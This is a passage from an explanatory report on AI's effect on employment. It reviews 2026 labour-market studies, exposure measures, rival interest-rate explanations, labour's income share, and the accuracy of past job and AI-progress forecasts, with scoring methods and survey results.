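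Later reviews have mostly agreed with the Budget Lab. *What is really happening to jobs?*, which the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research published in July 2026, reports that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers whose occupations are most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. In the Census Bureau's survey of businesses, only 5 per cent reported any effect of AI on their employment, and as many reported gains as losses. But the unemployment rate for recent graduates reached 5.6 per cent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years.

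Anthropic's economists reached a similar result in March 2026. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) built a measure called "observed exposure", which combines what AI could do in an occupation with what people actually use it for. According to Digital Applied (2026), a business blog, they found no significant difference in unemployment between exposed and unexposed workers. The rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds found work in exposed occupations had fallen by 14 per cent, but that estimate was only marginally significant, so it is weak evidence on its own. It does agree in direction with the payroll records, and it comes from a company whose chief executive had forecast much worse.

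A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former US commerce secretary, finds a larger effect. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the report counts about 31.9 million white-collar jobs in the United States, 1.5 million fewer than there would be if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. Unlike the 700,000, which is a count, the 1.5 million depends on a trend line that ends before the pandemic. The researchers name higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic hiring as other possible causes.

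### Hiring, layoffs and the natural rate

Even if AI causes few layoffs, it can raise unemployment by making it harder to find a job. Two Federal Reserve economists have tried to measure how large this effect has been.

Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, matched people in the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate with scores for their occupation's exposure to AI and their industry's adoption of it. They judged adoption by how often job advertisements in the industry ask for AI skills. Software developers at computer firms score high on both, while hospital nurses score high on exposure but low on adoption.

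Workers with high scores on both make up about a quarter of the labour force. Their unemployment rate rose by nearly one percentage point between the end of 2022 and May 2026, compared with 0.4 points for workers with low scores on both. The difference came from hiring. Unemployed people's chances of finding a job fell more in the high-scoring group than in the others, while the rate of job loss changed by about as much as in the others. People in exposed jobs also reported more changes in their duties without changing employer, which suggests firms were reorganising the work.

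Ahn and Carollo used these flows to estimate the natural rate of unemployment. Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026), in the speech *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, describes this rate as unemployment's "long-run level, when the economy is in balance". Some unemployment remains even when the economy is neither in a slump nor overheating, because some people are always between jobs and others have skills that no nearby employer wants. If the natural rate has risen, lower interest rates cannot bring unemployment back to its old level for long without pushing up inflation.

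If a share s of employed people lose their jobs each month and a share f of unemployed people find one, the unemployment rate settles at s ÷ (s + f). For workers with high exposure and adoption, the averages since 2012 are 0.7 per cent for s and 22.9 per cent for f, which gives 0.7 ÷ 23.6, or 3.0 per cent. If the share finding a job fell to 20 per cent, the rate would rise to 0.7 ÷ 20.7, or 3.4 per cent, even if the share losing one stayed the same. Because this group is a quarter of the labour force, the national rate would rise by about 0.1 percentage points.

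The full calculation, which separates long-run trends from the business cycle, gives a rise of about 0.2 percentage points in the national natural rate of unemployment between the end of 2022 and mid-2026, or about 340,000 people in a labour force of roughly 170 million. Workers in exposed occupations account for about 0.17 points of that rise.

Ahn and Carollo stress that the estimate is very uncertain, and their method may have exaggerated it. They assumed that a business cycle lasts about three years, so they could have counted a longer hiring slump as a lasting trend. They also found that job-finding among the most affected workers recovered somewhat in the first half of 2026. Such an early recovery could fit a pause in hiring while firms worked out what AI could do, but not a permanent change in what employers want.

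### Why exposure measures disagree

Ahn and Carollo found that unemployment had risen most among the most exposed workers, whereas SIEPR found that it had not. Both used the same household survey, but their results differ because they counted different workers as exposed.

SIEPR used a score published in 2021, before chatbots, and compared the top and bottom fifths of workers. Ahn and Carollo used a score for language models and grouped people by the share of their tasks that such models could speed up. Their top band, where that share is at least three-quarters, holds only 4 per cent of the labour force, mainly programmers, bookkeepers and data-entry clerks. Unemployment in that band rose by 1.4 points, a rise that would be diluted in a group five times as large, such as SIEPR's top fifth. The results also depend on how a study treats people who have never had a job, since they have no occupation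 to score. When Ahn and Carollo assigned them likely occupations, the rise in unemployment in the least exposed band went from 0.4 to 0.9 points.

Scores can also differ because some measure exposure and others measure usage, which is what workers already do with AI. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* reports that several clerical occupations rank high on exposure and low on usage. The Budget Lab's researchers found little correlation between the two, partly because their usage data came from Claude, which people use heavily for coding. Some scores come from human judges and others from language models, and a score from 2023 describes tools that firms have since replaced.

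The choice of exposure score matters less for young workers than for the whole workforce. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other scores, and with each one employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 10 to 13 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But changing the score does not separate the effect of AI from that of another trait if all exposed occupations share it, such as a dependence on cheap borrowing.

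### The interest-rate explanation

In March 2022 the Federal Reserve began its sharpest series of interest-rate rises in four decades, to bring down inflation. When borrowing costs more, firms postpone expansion and stop hiring, and people looking for a first job suffer most. Iscenko and Curto Millet argue in *Looking for the Ladder* (2026) that the rate rises explain what the Stanford researchers saw. Both work for Google, which has a commercial reason to prefer that explanation, but others can check the dates and figures behind their argument.

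Advertisements for the jobs most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, months before ChatGPT's release that November, and fell sharply for the rest of the year. Among young software engineers and customer service workers, almost half of the fall in employment after November 2022 had happened by June 2023. OpenAI did not release a version of ChatGPT for large companies until August 2023. Firms across the country are unlikely to have rebuilt their work around a chatbot in six months.

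A hiring freeze also shrinks the youngest group automatically. If a profession with 100 workers of each age from 22 to 65 hires and dismisses nobody for a year, it ends the year with no 22-year-olds. The group aged 22 to 25 falls from 400 to 300, or by 25 per cent, while every older group stays level because younger colleagues age into it. So a freeze that applied to all ages would look as if it had targeted the young. Iscenko and Curto Millet add that advertisements for junior and senior posts in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel.

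The two sides disagree about whether exposed jobs are especially sensitive to interest rates. Iscenko and Curto Millet say they are, because 38 per cent of the most exposed workers are in information, finance, and professional and technical services, against less than 2 per cent of the least exposed. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses estimates by Gregor Zens and colleagues of how strongly employment in each occupation reacts to rates, and finds that exposed jobs are on average less sensitive. Construction, for example, depends heavily on borrowing and has little exposure to AI.

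The August 2026 revision allowed for each rival explanation in turn. The table shows how far employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged growth in the least exposed fifth.

| Allowing for | Shortfall, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | 9.1 |
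| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates make almost no difference. But the estimates by Zens and colleagues come from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflect goods-producing industries, so they may not capture how office employers reacted in 2022.

Adjusting for education narrows the gap most, by half. If the pandemic damaged graduates' training, or employers wanted fewer graduates for reasons other than AI, the smaller figure is closer to AI's effect. But AI is best at the written-down knowledge that universities teach, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's effect. The figure after adjusting for all three factors could be due to chance.

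The timing of the decline is more informative. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same firms, so that a firm-wide freeze could not distort the result, the decline in exposed jobs became significant only in 2024. They acknowledged that other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. The overall gap kept widening until June 2026, although interest rates had already stabilised and begun to fall. If higher rates were the main cause, the gap should have stopped growing. Interest rates are therefore a good explanation for the decline in 2022 and 2023, but a poor one for its continuation in 2025 and 2026.

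The within-firm result is now less secure, though. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that after they improved their data, these estimates still pointed the same way but varied more with the details of the method.

Another approach is to follow firms that adopt AI. SIEPR cites a study in which employment at companies that bought AI services grew by 10 per cent over the next two years. This is weak evidence that AI creates jobs, because firms that are already growing are more likely to buy new tools.

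### France, Canada and Denmark

Evidence from other countries is also mixed. In October 2026 the Banque de France reported, in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. The French pattern closely matches the American one, but interest rates could also explain it, because the European Central Bank had started raising them in July 2022.

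Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring had fallen in Canada too, but it also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. This counts against AI as the main cause there, since AI that writes text and code should not stop employers from hiring young people for manual work.

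Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked Danish workers' use of AI to official records of their pay and hours. They found that AI had changed how people spent their time at work but had no measurable effect on either. Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that Denmark also had a decline in early-career employment, which Humlum and Vestergaard could not attribute to AI. Results from one small country may not carry over to the United States, where employers can dismiss people more easily.

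### What a healthy economy can hide

All of these data come from years without a recession. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs studied several decades of earlier automation and concluded in October 2026 that the absence of a recession matters a great deal. According to Lichtenberg, the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerk, secretary and machine operator, held steady while the economy grew, dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not climb back afterwards.

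Like Slichter in 1929, Briggs thinks that companies tend to automate when sales weaken. Across 25 occupations that past technologies had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4 per cent over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. At that rate, such occupations would lose an extra 12 per cent of their jobs if unemployment went from 4 to 7 per cent. Two of his colleagues had warned a year earlier that AI's full effect on work might not become apparent until a recession.

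This makes the calm figures for 2023 to 2026 less reassuring. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that unemployment was 4 per cent that month, although employers cut jobs when economists had expected them to add 90,000. We would expect low unemployment if AI could replace few people, but also if it could already replace many and firms were in no hurry to act while business was good.

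In good times, hiring data are more revealing than layoff data, because a firm can leave a post empty without the cost and bad publicity of a layoff. That may be why almost all the effects found so far are in hiring.

Briggs's finding rests on only four episodes, one of them a pandemic, and on machines that mostly did routine work. Recessions also destroy jobs by themselves, which is what economists argued about in the 1960s. But if weak spending had been the only cause, routine jobs should have returned when spending did. In the next recession, jobs still missing several years into the recovery will therefore be much stronger evidence about AI's effect than the first wave of layoffs.

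### Labour's share of income

Machines can also reduce workers' income without putting them out of work. In the example based on Lawrence Summers's equation, total wages fell from half of output to less than a third while everyone kept working, so the unemployment rate would not have shown the loss.

In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of American gross domestic income, the total income earned in producing the country's output. The International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) that this put 2026 on track to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. One percentage point of gross domestic income is roughly $300 billion a year.

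Labour's share of output falls whenever output per hour grows faster than hourly pay. BLS estimated that output per hour grew 2.1 per cent over the year to the third quarter. If real pay per hour had risen by a hypothetical 1 per cent, a share of 50 per cent would have fallen to about 49.5 in that year, even if nobody had lost a job. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) describes wage growth that month as weak.

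A fall in labour's share, however, is poor evidence of what caused it. Krugman was already worried about the share in 2012, long before ChatGPT. AI could also lower it without replacing anyone, if firms that sell chips and computing power earn very large profits from the rush to build data centres. And because the figure counts only employees, it falls when people leave a payroll to work for themselves, even if they earn as much as before.

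## How accurate the forecasts were before and after the reversals

Most of these changes of mind are old enough to compare with what followed. The table shows whether each person's later view was closer to what happened than the earlier one, even if both were wrong. Some people in it, such as Summers and Imas, changed their minds without strictly reversing a forecast. The table leaves out Leontief, Amodei and Goldman Sachs because they hardened, softened or adjusted a forecast without abandoning it.

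| Person | Date | Direction | Signal | Horizon stated? | Outcome | Was the later view closer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ricardo | 1821 | Towards alarm | A worked argument | No | Weavers' pay collapsed, but output and employment grew | Yes on harm to workers, no on total output |
| McCulloch | 1821 | Away from alarm | Ricardo's letter | No | As for Ricardo | Yes on jobs, no on wages |
| Slichter | 1932 | Towards alarm | Probably the Depression | No | Wartime spending ended the Depression | No |
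| Hansen | 1938 | Away from blaming machines | The 1937 crash | No | As for Slichter | Yes on the cause, no on how long it would last |
| Brynjolfsson and McAfee | 2011 | Towards alarm | Driverless cars | No | Driverless taxis on sale by 2025 | Yes on machines, unclear on jobs |
| Krugman | 2012–13 | Towards alarm | Record profits in a weak economy | No | Unemployment halved by 2019; labour's share fell below half in 2026 | No on jobs, yes on income |
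| Summers | 2013 | Towards alarm | Driverless cars, men without work | Ten years, for men's joblessness | Slightly fewer men without work than he projected | Unclear, as he gave no earlier figure |
| Krugman | 2019 | Away from alarm | Not stated | No | Unemployment was 4% in November 2026 | Yes on jobs, so far |
| Imas, Kinder | 2024, 2026 | Towards alarm | Better AI tools | No | AI improved fast; total employment held up | Yes on AI, too early on jobs |
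| Hinton | 2025 | Away from alarm, on timing | Radiologists stayed in demand | Only in 2016: five to ten years | Record number of training places in 2025 | Yes |
| Altman | 2026 | Away from alarm | Expected job losses did not appear | No | Hiring of young people fell; total employment held up | Yes, so far |

### Which signals led to better forecasts

High unemployment misled both Slichter in 1932 and Krugman in 2012–13 into blaming technology for damage that mostly disappeared when spending recovered. A slump also changed Hansen's mind, but he explained the unemployment around him better because he asked why firms had stopped investing. Still, like most people who forecast during a slump, he wrongly expected it to last.

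Demonstrations improved forecasts of what machines could do. Brynjolfsson, McAfee and Imas were right that computers were more capable than they had thought, but the effect on jobs remained as uncertain as before. Changing sides because of arguments had mixed results. Ricardo and McCulloch did so within months of each other, and each ended up half right, because reasoning about an imaginary capitalist could show that harm was possible but not how many weavers would be harmed.

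Hinton and Altman had the best evidence for revising their forecasts, because the job losses they expected had not arrived. Their revisions were also the easiest kind to get right, since they matched the forecasts to what had already happened. We will learn more from how accurate the revised forecasts are over the next few years. The eleven cases in the table are too few to establish a rule, and anyone who classifies them already knows how most of them turned out.

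### Does alarm rise with unemployment?

Alarm about machines taking jobs often accompanies high unemployment and tends to fade in recoveries. American unemployment was above 10 per cent when Leontief compared workers to horses and 7.9 per cent when Krugman wrote about robots and robber barons. According to an article from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the automation scare of the 1960s "faded into the background" once unemployment had fallen to 3.5 per cent.

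Optimism and worry about machines have not always followed the state of the economy. Keynes wrote his optimistic essay about abundance in 1930, as unemployment rose sharply. Americans began arguing about technological unemployment in 1927, during a boom, and the open letter of July 2026 appeared when unemployment was low. The public was worried that year too. Feedbagel's *AI-driven job anxiety reaches record levels among American workers* cites a survey in which the average person put their chance of losing their job within five years at 22 per cent, higher than during the financial crisis of 2007–09.

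The alarm in 1927 came from new factory statistics, and the alarm in 2026 came from the new abilities of AI. Both were responses to evidence about machines, so we can't dismiss the present alarm as a side effect of a recession, though it could still be wrong. The alarm of the 1920s is hard to judge even now, because the Depression arrived before anyone could see where the displaced factory workers would have gone.

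### Capability, speed and net employment

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated what machines could do. Simon expected machines to be able to do any human work within twenty years, while Levy and Murnane thought machines could not make a left turn in traffic.

Until recently, forecasters who misjudged how fast firms would adopt machines mostly overestimated the speed. Howell's projections for robots and Roessner's for office automation are examples from the 1980s. The famous pessimists about net employment, including Slichter, the Triple Revolution committee and Leontief, underestimated how many new jobs would appear.

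Errors in a forecast can cancel out, so it may be right for the wrong reasons. In 1989 BLS projected that the American labour force would reach 141.1 million in 2000, and the actual figure was 140.9 million. Stekler and Thomas (2005), in *Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000*, found that two larger errors had offset each other. The Census Bureau had projected too small a population, and BLS had expected too large a share of it to work or look for work. If BLS had known the true population, its projection would have been 3.8 million too high. Simon's forecast that people would keep their jobs was also right for the wrong reason, because the machines he expected never came.

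### Which forecasts people remember

The table lists people whose changes of mind became well known, which creates selection bias, because how a forecast turned out can affect whether we hear about it. Suppose 100 economists make forecasts and 80 are right. If people remember half of the errors but only a tenth of the successes, they will remember ten errors and eight successes, and conclude that economists are usually wrong.

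Forecasters who drew little attention are easy to overlook. Mokyr and colleagues cite Ewan Clague, a labour economist who wrote in 1935 that machines would go on displacing workers faster than the economy reabsorbed them. From 1946 to 1965 Clague ran the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which published figures showing that most Americans had work. If he ever publicly withdrew his forecast, the reversal did not become famous. Edna Lonigan, an economist at the Department of Labor, wrote in 1939 that unemployment had "little to do with machines", and few people remember that she was right.

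Wessel (2015), in *A century of the Monthly Labor Review*, admits that he got a forecast wrong. In a 1998 book, he had predicted that more people would go to college and that this would narrow the pay gap between graduates and others, but the gap kept widening. He wrote "I was wrong" in an essay for a statistical journal's centenary, where few people would see it. People who were famous at the time can also drop out of the record. Shiller (2019), in *Narratives about Technology-Induced Job Degradations Then and Now*, describes Robert Theobald, who argued in the 1960s for a guaranteed income. Theobald was briefly better known than Paul Samuelson and is now almost forgotten.

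People also pick the case that suits their argument. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) uses Hinton's mistake about radiologists to argue that AI in general raises productivity without eliminating jobs. One occupation cannot support that claim, especially one that became a well-known example because a forecast about it failed.

Some outcomes are also ambiguous. Clague expected technological unemployment to remain high, and unemployment did stay high for the rest of the 1930s. His forecast looks right if we check the unemployment rate in 1939, but wrong if we check it in 1945 or ask what caused the unemployment. Küsters and Schneider point out that economists seldom say how long people must be out of work before they count as technologically unemployed. Even the outcome of the Industrial Revolution depends on how we measure it. In a May 2026 article, The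 Economist argues that British workers' pay looks better if we adjust it for the prices of the goods Britain produced instead of the prices consumers paid.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave an event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for the worst possible one. The score for several forecasts is the average of their individual scores.

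AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) provides five predictions to practise on. By August 2026 one had come true, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Four had failed: that radiologists would become obsolete, that AI would write 90 per cent of code, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Here is how people who gave every prediction the same probability would have scored:

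| Probability given each time | Score when the event did not happen | Score when it did | Average over four misses and one hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.04 | (4 × 0.64 + 0.04) ÷ 5 = 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 | (4 × 0.04 + 0.64) ÷ 5 = 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | (4 × 0.01 + 0.81) ÷ 5 = 0.17 |

The forecaster who always said 80 per cent did worse than someone tossing a coin, while one who always said 10 per cent did well without knowing anything about AI, because the site collects the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be extreme. If four of the five predictions had come true, the 10 per cent forecaster would have scored 0.65 and the 80 per cent forecaster 0.16, where lower is better. Two forecasters' scores are therefore comparable only if they answered the same questions, and someone should choose those questions before anyone knows the answers.

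We can't give Brier scores to the people in the table of reversals, because a Brier score compares a stated probability with the outcome, and they stated no probabilities. Ricardo wrote that machinery was "often" injurious, and Summers that he was no longer "so completely certain". Such statements can still turn out to be more or less accurate.

### A base rate from history

We can estimate how likely mass unemployment is this time by starting from how often machines have caused it before, which appears to be never. *AI and the Economy* (2026) concludes that employment generally kept growing through earlier waves of technology, and *More than programming?* (2023) counts more than 70 million jobs added in the United States since the Triple Revolution letter of 1964. *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (2024) cites an estimate that cars created 7.5 million American jobs, about ten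 times as many as they displaced.

But a probability of zero would be too confident after so few cases. Laplace's rule estimates the probability as (hits + 1) ÷ (cases + 2), as if the record had one more hit and one more miss. The formula follows from treating every hit rate *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. After *n* cases without a hit, each rate is weighted by (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance of *n* misses in a row at that rate. The weighted average of the rates is then 1 ÷ (*n* + 2).

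The five waves of machines in the table below are textile machinery, the mechanised factories of the 1920s and 1930s, post-war automation, the microchip, and the robots and software since 1990.

| What we count | Hits | Cases | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass unemployment in five waves of machines | 0 | 5 | 1/7 = 14% |
| The same, treating the 1930s as a hit | 1 | 5 | 2/7 = 29% |
| Only the two waves that brought computers into offices | 0 | 2 | 1/4 = 25% |
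| No cases, because AI is unlike any earlier machine | 0 | 0 | 1/2 = 50% |
| Mass unemployment in each decade from 1821 to 2020 | 0 | 20 | 1/22 = 5% |
| Lasting losses for a particular group, in five waves | 3 | 5 | 4/7 = 57% |

The estimate for mass unemployment ranges from 5 to 50 per cent based on the same historical facts. Part of that range comes from a difference in units, because the 5 per cent is a rate per decade. Over a four-decade wave it comes to about 17 per cent, close to the 14 per cent in the first row.

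The rest is a real disagreement about which cases resemble AI. People who think AI is just another machine will use the first row, while those who think it replaces the reasoning that displaced workers used to fall back on will use the third or fourth, which offer less history.

The last row uses the same cases but a different outcome, serious harm to some group. It includes the hand-loom weavers, American men without a high-school diploma after 1969, and the places that bought the most robots, although trade also hurt the second group. On this record, such harm is more likely than not, even though mass unemployment is unlikely.

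*Technology and jobs* (2022) reviewed 127 studies of industrialised countries since the 1980s and found that technology's net effect on employment was more often positive than negative. The studies cover the same few decades and many of the same machines, so they are closer to one or two cases than to 127. Counting each study as a separate case would give 1 ÷ 129, or less than 1 per cent, but would overstate the evidence.

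### BLS's record

BLS has published numerical projections of employment since 1960 and later compares them with what happened. Rosenthal (1999), in *The quality of BLS projections*, brought together the results for individual occupations:

| Projection | Occupations checked | Correct on growth or decline | Average error in number of jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–75 | 76 | 84% | 20.8% |
| 1970–80 | 64 | 78% | 22.4% |
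| 1980–90 | 132 | 81% | 21.1% |
| 1984–95 | 348 | 72% | 24.0% |

Better data and models did not make the projections more accurate. Even specialists with no reason to exaggerate misjudged employment in a typical occupation by a fifth or more.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) also tended to err towards optimism. Across the four sets of projections, it got the direction wrong for 147 occupations, and in 127 of those it had projected growth for an occupation that shrank. A BLS summary of the projections for 1988–2000 gives the example of secretaries, one of the largest office occupations. BLS expected them to gain 385,000 jobs, but they lost 59,000, partly because office technology made them more productive and managers did more routine office work themselves. In the same years, Leontief was too pessimistic about total employment.

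BLS then changed its methods. It projected declines in 39 occupations for 1984–95 and in 125 for 1996–2006. It expected the number of crossing guards, one of the 125, to fall by 9.2 per cent, but Wessel reports that it rose by 14.5 per cent.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2014–24, the most recent, reports that the bureau correctly projected growth or decline 86 per cent of the time, up from 77 per cent for 2012–22. That is only slightly better than the 82 per cent it would have scored by projecting growth for all 22 major groups, 18 of which grew between 2014 and 2024. BLS also projected average growth of 6.5 per cent, but the actual figure was 12.9 per cent.

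A better test compares BLS's forecasts with a simple rule that every occupation keeps its share of all jobs. BLS was more accurate for 475 of 820 occupations, and some of its largest gains over the rule came in office and factory work, where machines have long been replacing people. Its forecast of the share of office and administrative workers was off by 1.44 percentage points, compared with 2.07 for the rule.

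BLS has also checked 27 occupations that writers on automation often name as vulnerable, among them truck drivers, cashiers and translators. It had projected that together they would grow by 7.8 per cent between 2008 and 2018, and they grew by 7.5 per cent, slightly faster than employment as a whole. The total hides large errors that cancelled out:

| Occupation | Projected change, 2008–18 | Actual change |
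|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Telemarketers | −11.1% | −50.9% |
| Customer service representatives | +17.7% | +32.0% |
| Interpreters and translators | +22.2% | +49.4% |

Changes in how BLS classifies jobs may explain some of these gaps. Even so, forecasts for large groups of occupations are much more reliable than forecasts for single occupations, which are what people need when choosing a career.

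BLS's record is not evidence of whether machines cause mass unemployment, because its projections assume full employment in the final year, meaning that nearly everyone who wants a job has one. They estimate only how work will be divided among occupations.

### Todd's review of AI forecasts

Forecasts of AI progress itself have recently tended to be too slow. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public did worst. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and they were only slightly off.

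| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI's score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

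Most forecasters were less bullish than Todd, so they missed the two test scores by more. The largest error was on famous open problems in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve something like a Millennium Prize problem until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent, which would give a Brier score of (0.07 − 1)², or 0.86.

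Even so, the boldest forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI automating its own development and reaching superintelligence within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, checked its numerical predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found progress running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They later raised that estimate to 75 per cent.

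Although almost everyone underestimated AI, most forecasters were right about its effect on jobs. According to Todd's own review, most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and there was none.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster in early 2025 expected AI to be able to do 10 per cent of office work by the end of 2026, and expected this to reduce employment by 0.2 per cent. AI turns out to be able to do 30 per cent, and employment falls by 0.2 per cent. The employment forecast was right only because the forecaster underestimated AI's progress and overestimated how much a given amount of progress would reduce employment. If the forecaster had foreseen the faster progress and tripled the job losses to match, the forecast would have been 0.6 per cent, three times the actual fall.

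Slow adoption explains only part of this, because people took up AI faster than forecasters expected, as the figures for revenue and AI-assisted tasks show. A firm can pay for AI and use it every day without cutting a job, and it may spend the time saved on checking results, serving more customers or doing things that nobody had time for before.

The same evidence does not show that the losses will stay small. Employment may respond weakly to AI, or it may respond strongly after a delay, as it did when firms cut routine jobs during recessions rather than when the machines first became available. Either possibility would explain the small losses of 2025 and 2026, so an accurate forecast for those years does not show which is correct.

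## Building and updating a forecast of AI's effect on work

Many of the forecasters in this record went wrong by leaving something out. Six steps would have caught most of the errors:

1. Name the outcome, the place and the date. Leontief's horse comparison gave no date for the decline of human labour, so nobody could tell him that the time had passed.
2. Forecast AI's abilities, its adoption by employers and its effect on employment separately. Hinton went straight from software that reads scans to telling people not to train as radiologists.
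3. Describe several possible futures. Hansen forecast only one, in which the stagnation of the 1930s continued, and it did not include the post-war boom.
4. Forecast the outcome in each future. Simon forecast employment for a world in which machines could do any human work, and that world never arrived.
5. Give a range. Frey and Osborne became famous for the figure of 47 per cent, but other cut-offs would have given anything from 17 to 64.
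6. Write down in advance which signals would change the forecast. Altman admitted that AI had eliminated fewer entry-level jobs than he expected, but he had apparently never given a figure, so nobody else could check how wrong he was.

The survey that Karger and colleagues ran for the Forecasting Research Institute largely followed the first five steps, so it is a good model to copy.

### A question that someone can settle

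The researchers asked respondents to forecast, among other things, the US labour force participation rate at the start of 2030 and 2050. For each question, they named the official statistics that would settle it and showed the past figures. They also covered cases in which a question would stop making sense. For example, respondents were to enter zero for unemployment if they expected nobody to be working or looking for work.

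Participation is a good measure for this purpose because it moves less with the business cycle than unemployment does. But it also falls as the population ages, regardless of AI. To isolate AI's effect, a forecaster therefore needs two forecasts, one with AI and one with little of it. The median economist expected participation to fall by seven points between early 2026 and 2050 if AI progresses rapidly. About three of those points would be lost even if AI progresses slowly, so about four are the effect of faster AI.

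The economists' forecast for slow AI progress is itself uncertain. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes projections for Congress, expects participation of about 62 per cent in 2050, three points higher than that forecast. The difference is nearly as large as the effect the economists attributed to faster AI progress.

Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 until then, so Karger and colleagues also asked short-range questions, such as the unemployment rate in March 2026 and the yearly revenue of the largest AI company at the end of December 2026. Respondents whose ranges repeatedly miss the actual figures should widen their ranges for 2050.

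### Three futures for AI

The researchers wrote three descriptions of AI in 2030, counting an ability only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people. For each description, the table gives one example, the probability the average economist assigned to the description, and the median economist's forecasts if it came true.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance programming that AI can do in 2030 | Half of the jobs that take an experienced person a day | Almost all jobs that take up to five days | All of it, at least as well as any person |
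| Probability | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Working hours in which people use generative AI, 2030 | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% |
| Participation rate, 2030 | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% |
| Participation rate, 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |

The third row is a forecast of adoption, and it is much of the reason the forecasts below it are mild. In the rapid scenario, no bookkeeper or call-centre worker can outperform AI, and robots can wash the dishes and fix the plumbing in any home. The median economist still expected people to work without generative AI for three-quarters of their working hours in 2030. Someone who expects firms to adopt such machines much faster should expect a larger effect on jobs, even if they agree about what AI will be able to do.

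Karger and colleagues also asked for 80 per cent intervals. For participation in 2050, the median economist's range was 50 to 65 per cent overall and 45.5 to 61 per cent with rapid progress. The second range extends further below its middle figure than above it, so the economists saw more room for a very bad outcome than a very good one.

### Who answered

The researchers invited 4,866 experts, and 147 of them, or 3 per cent, finished the survey. The survey took eight hours on average and paid experts $100 an hour. After checking that people met the criteria, the researchers kept 69 economists and 52 AI experts, of whom 27 worked in the industry and 25 in policy. They added 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

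Only two of the economists who took part had been invited for being well known. The participants were also younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave more weight to the under-represented groups. Weighting cannot correct for other differences between people who will spend eight hours on a survey and those who won't.

The groups broadly agreed on participation in 2050 under rapid progress. The median AI expert expected 54.0 per cent and the median superforecaster 54.6 per cent, close to the economists' 55.0 per cent, while the public expected about 58 per cent. The AI experts were more pessimistic about unemployment, expecting 8 per cent for the same year and scenario, compared with the economists' 6 per cent.

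### What economists disagree about

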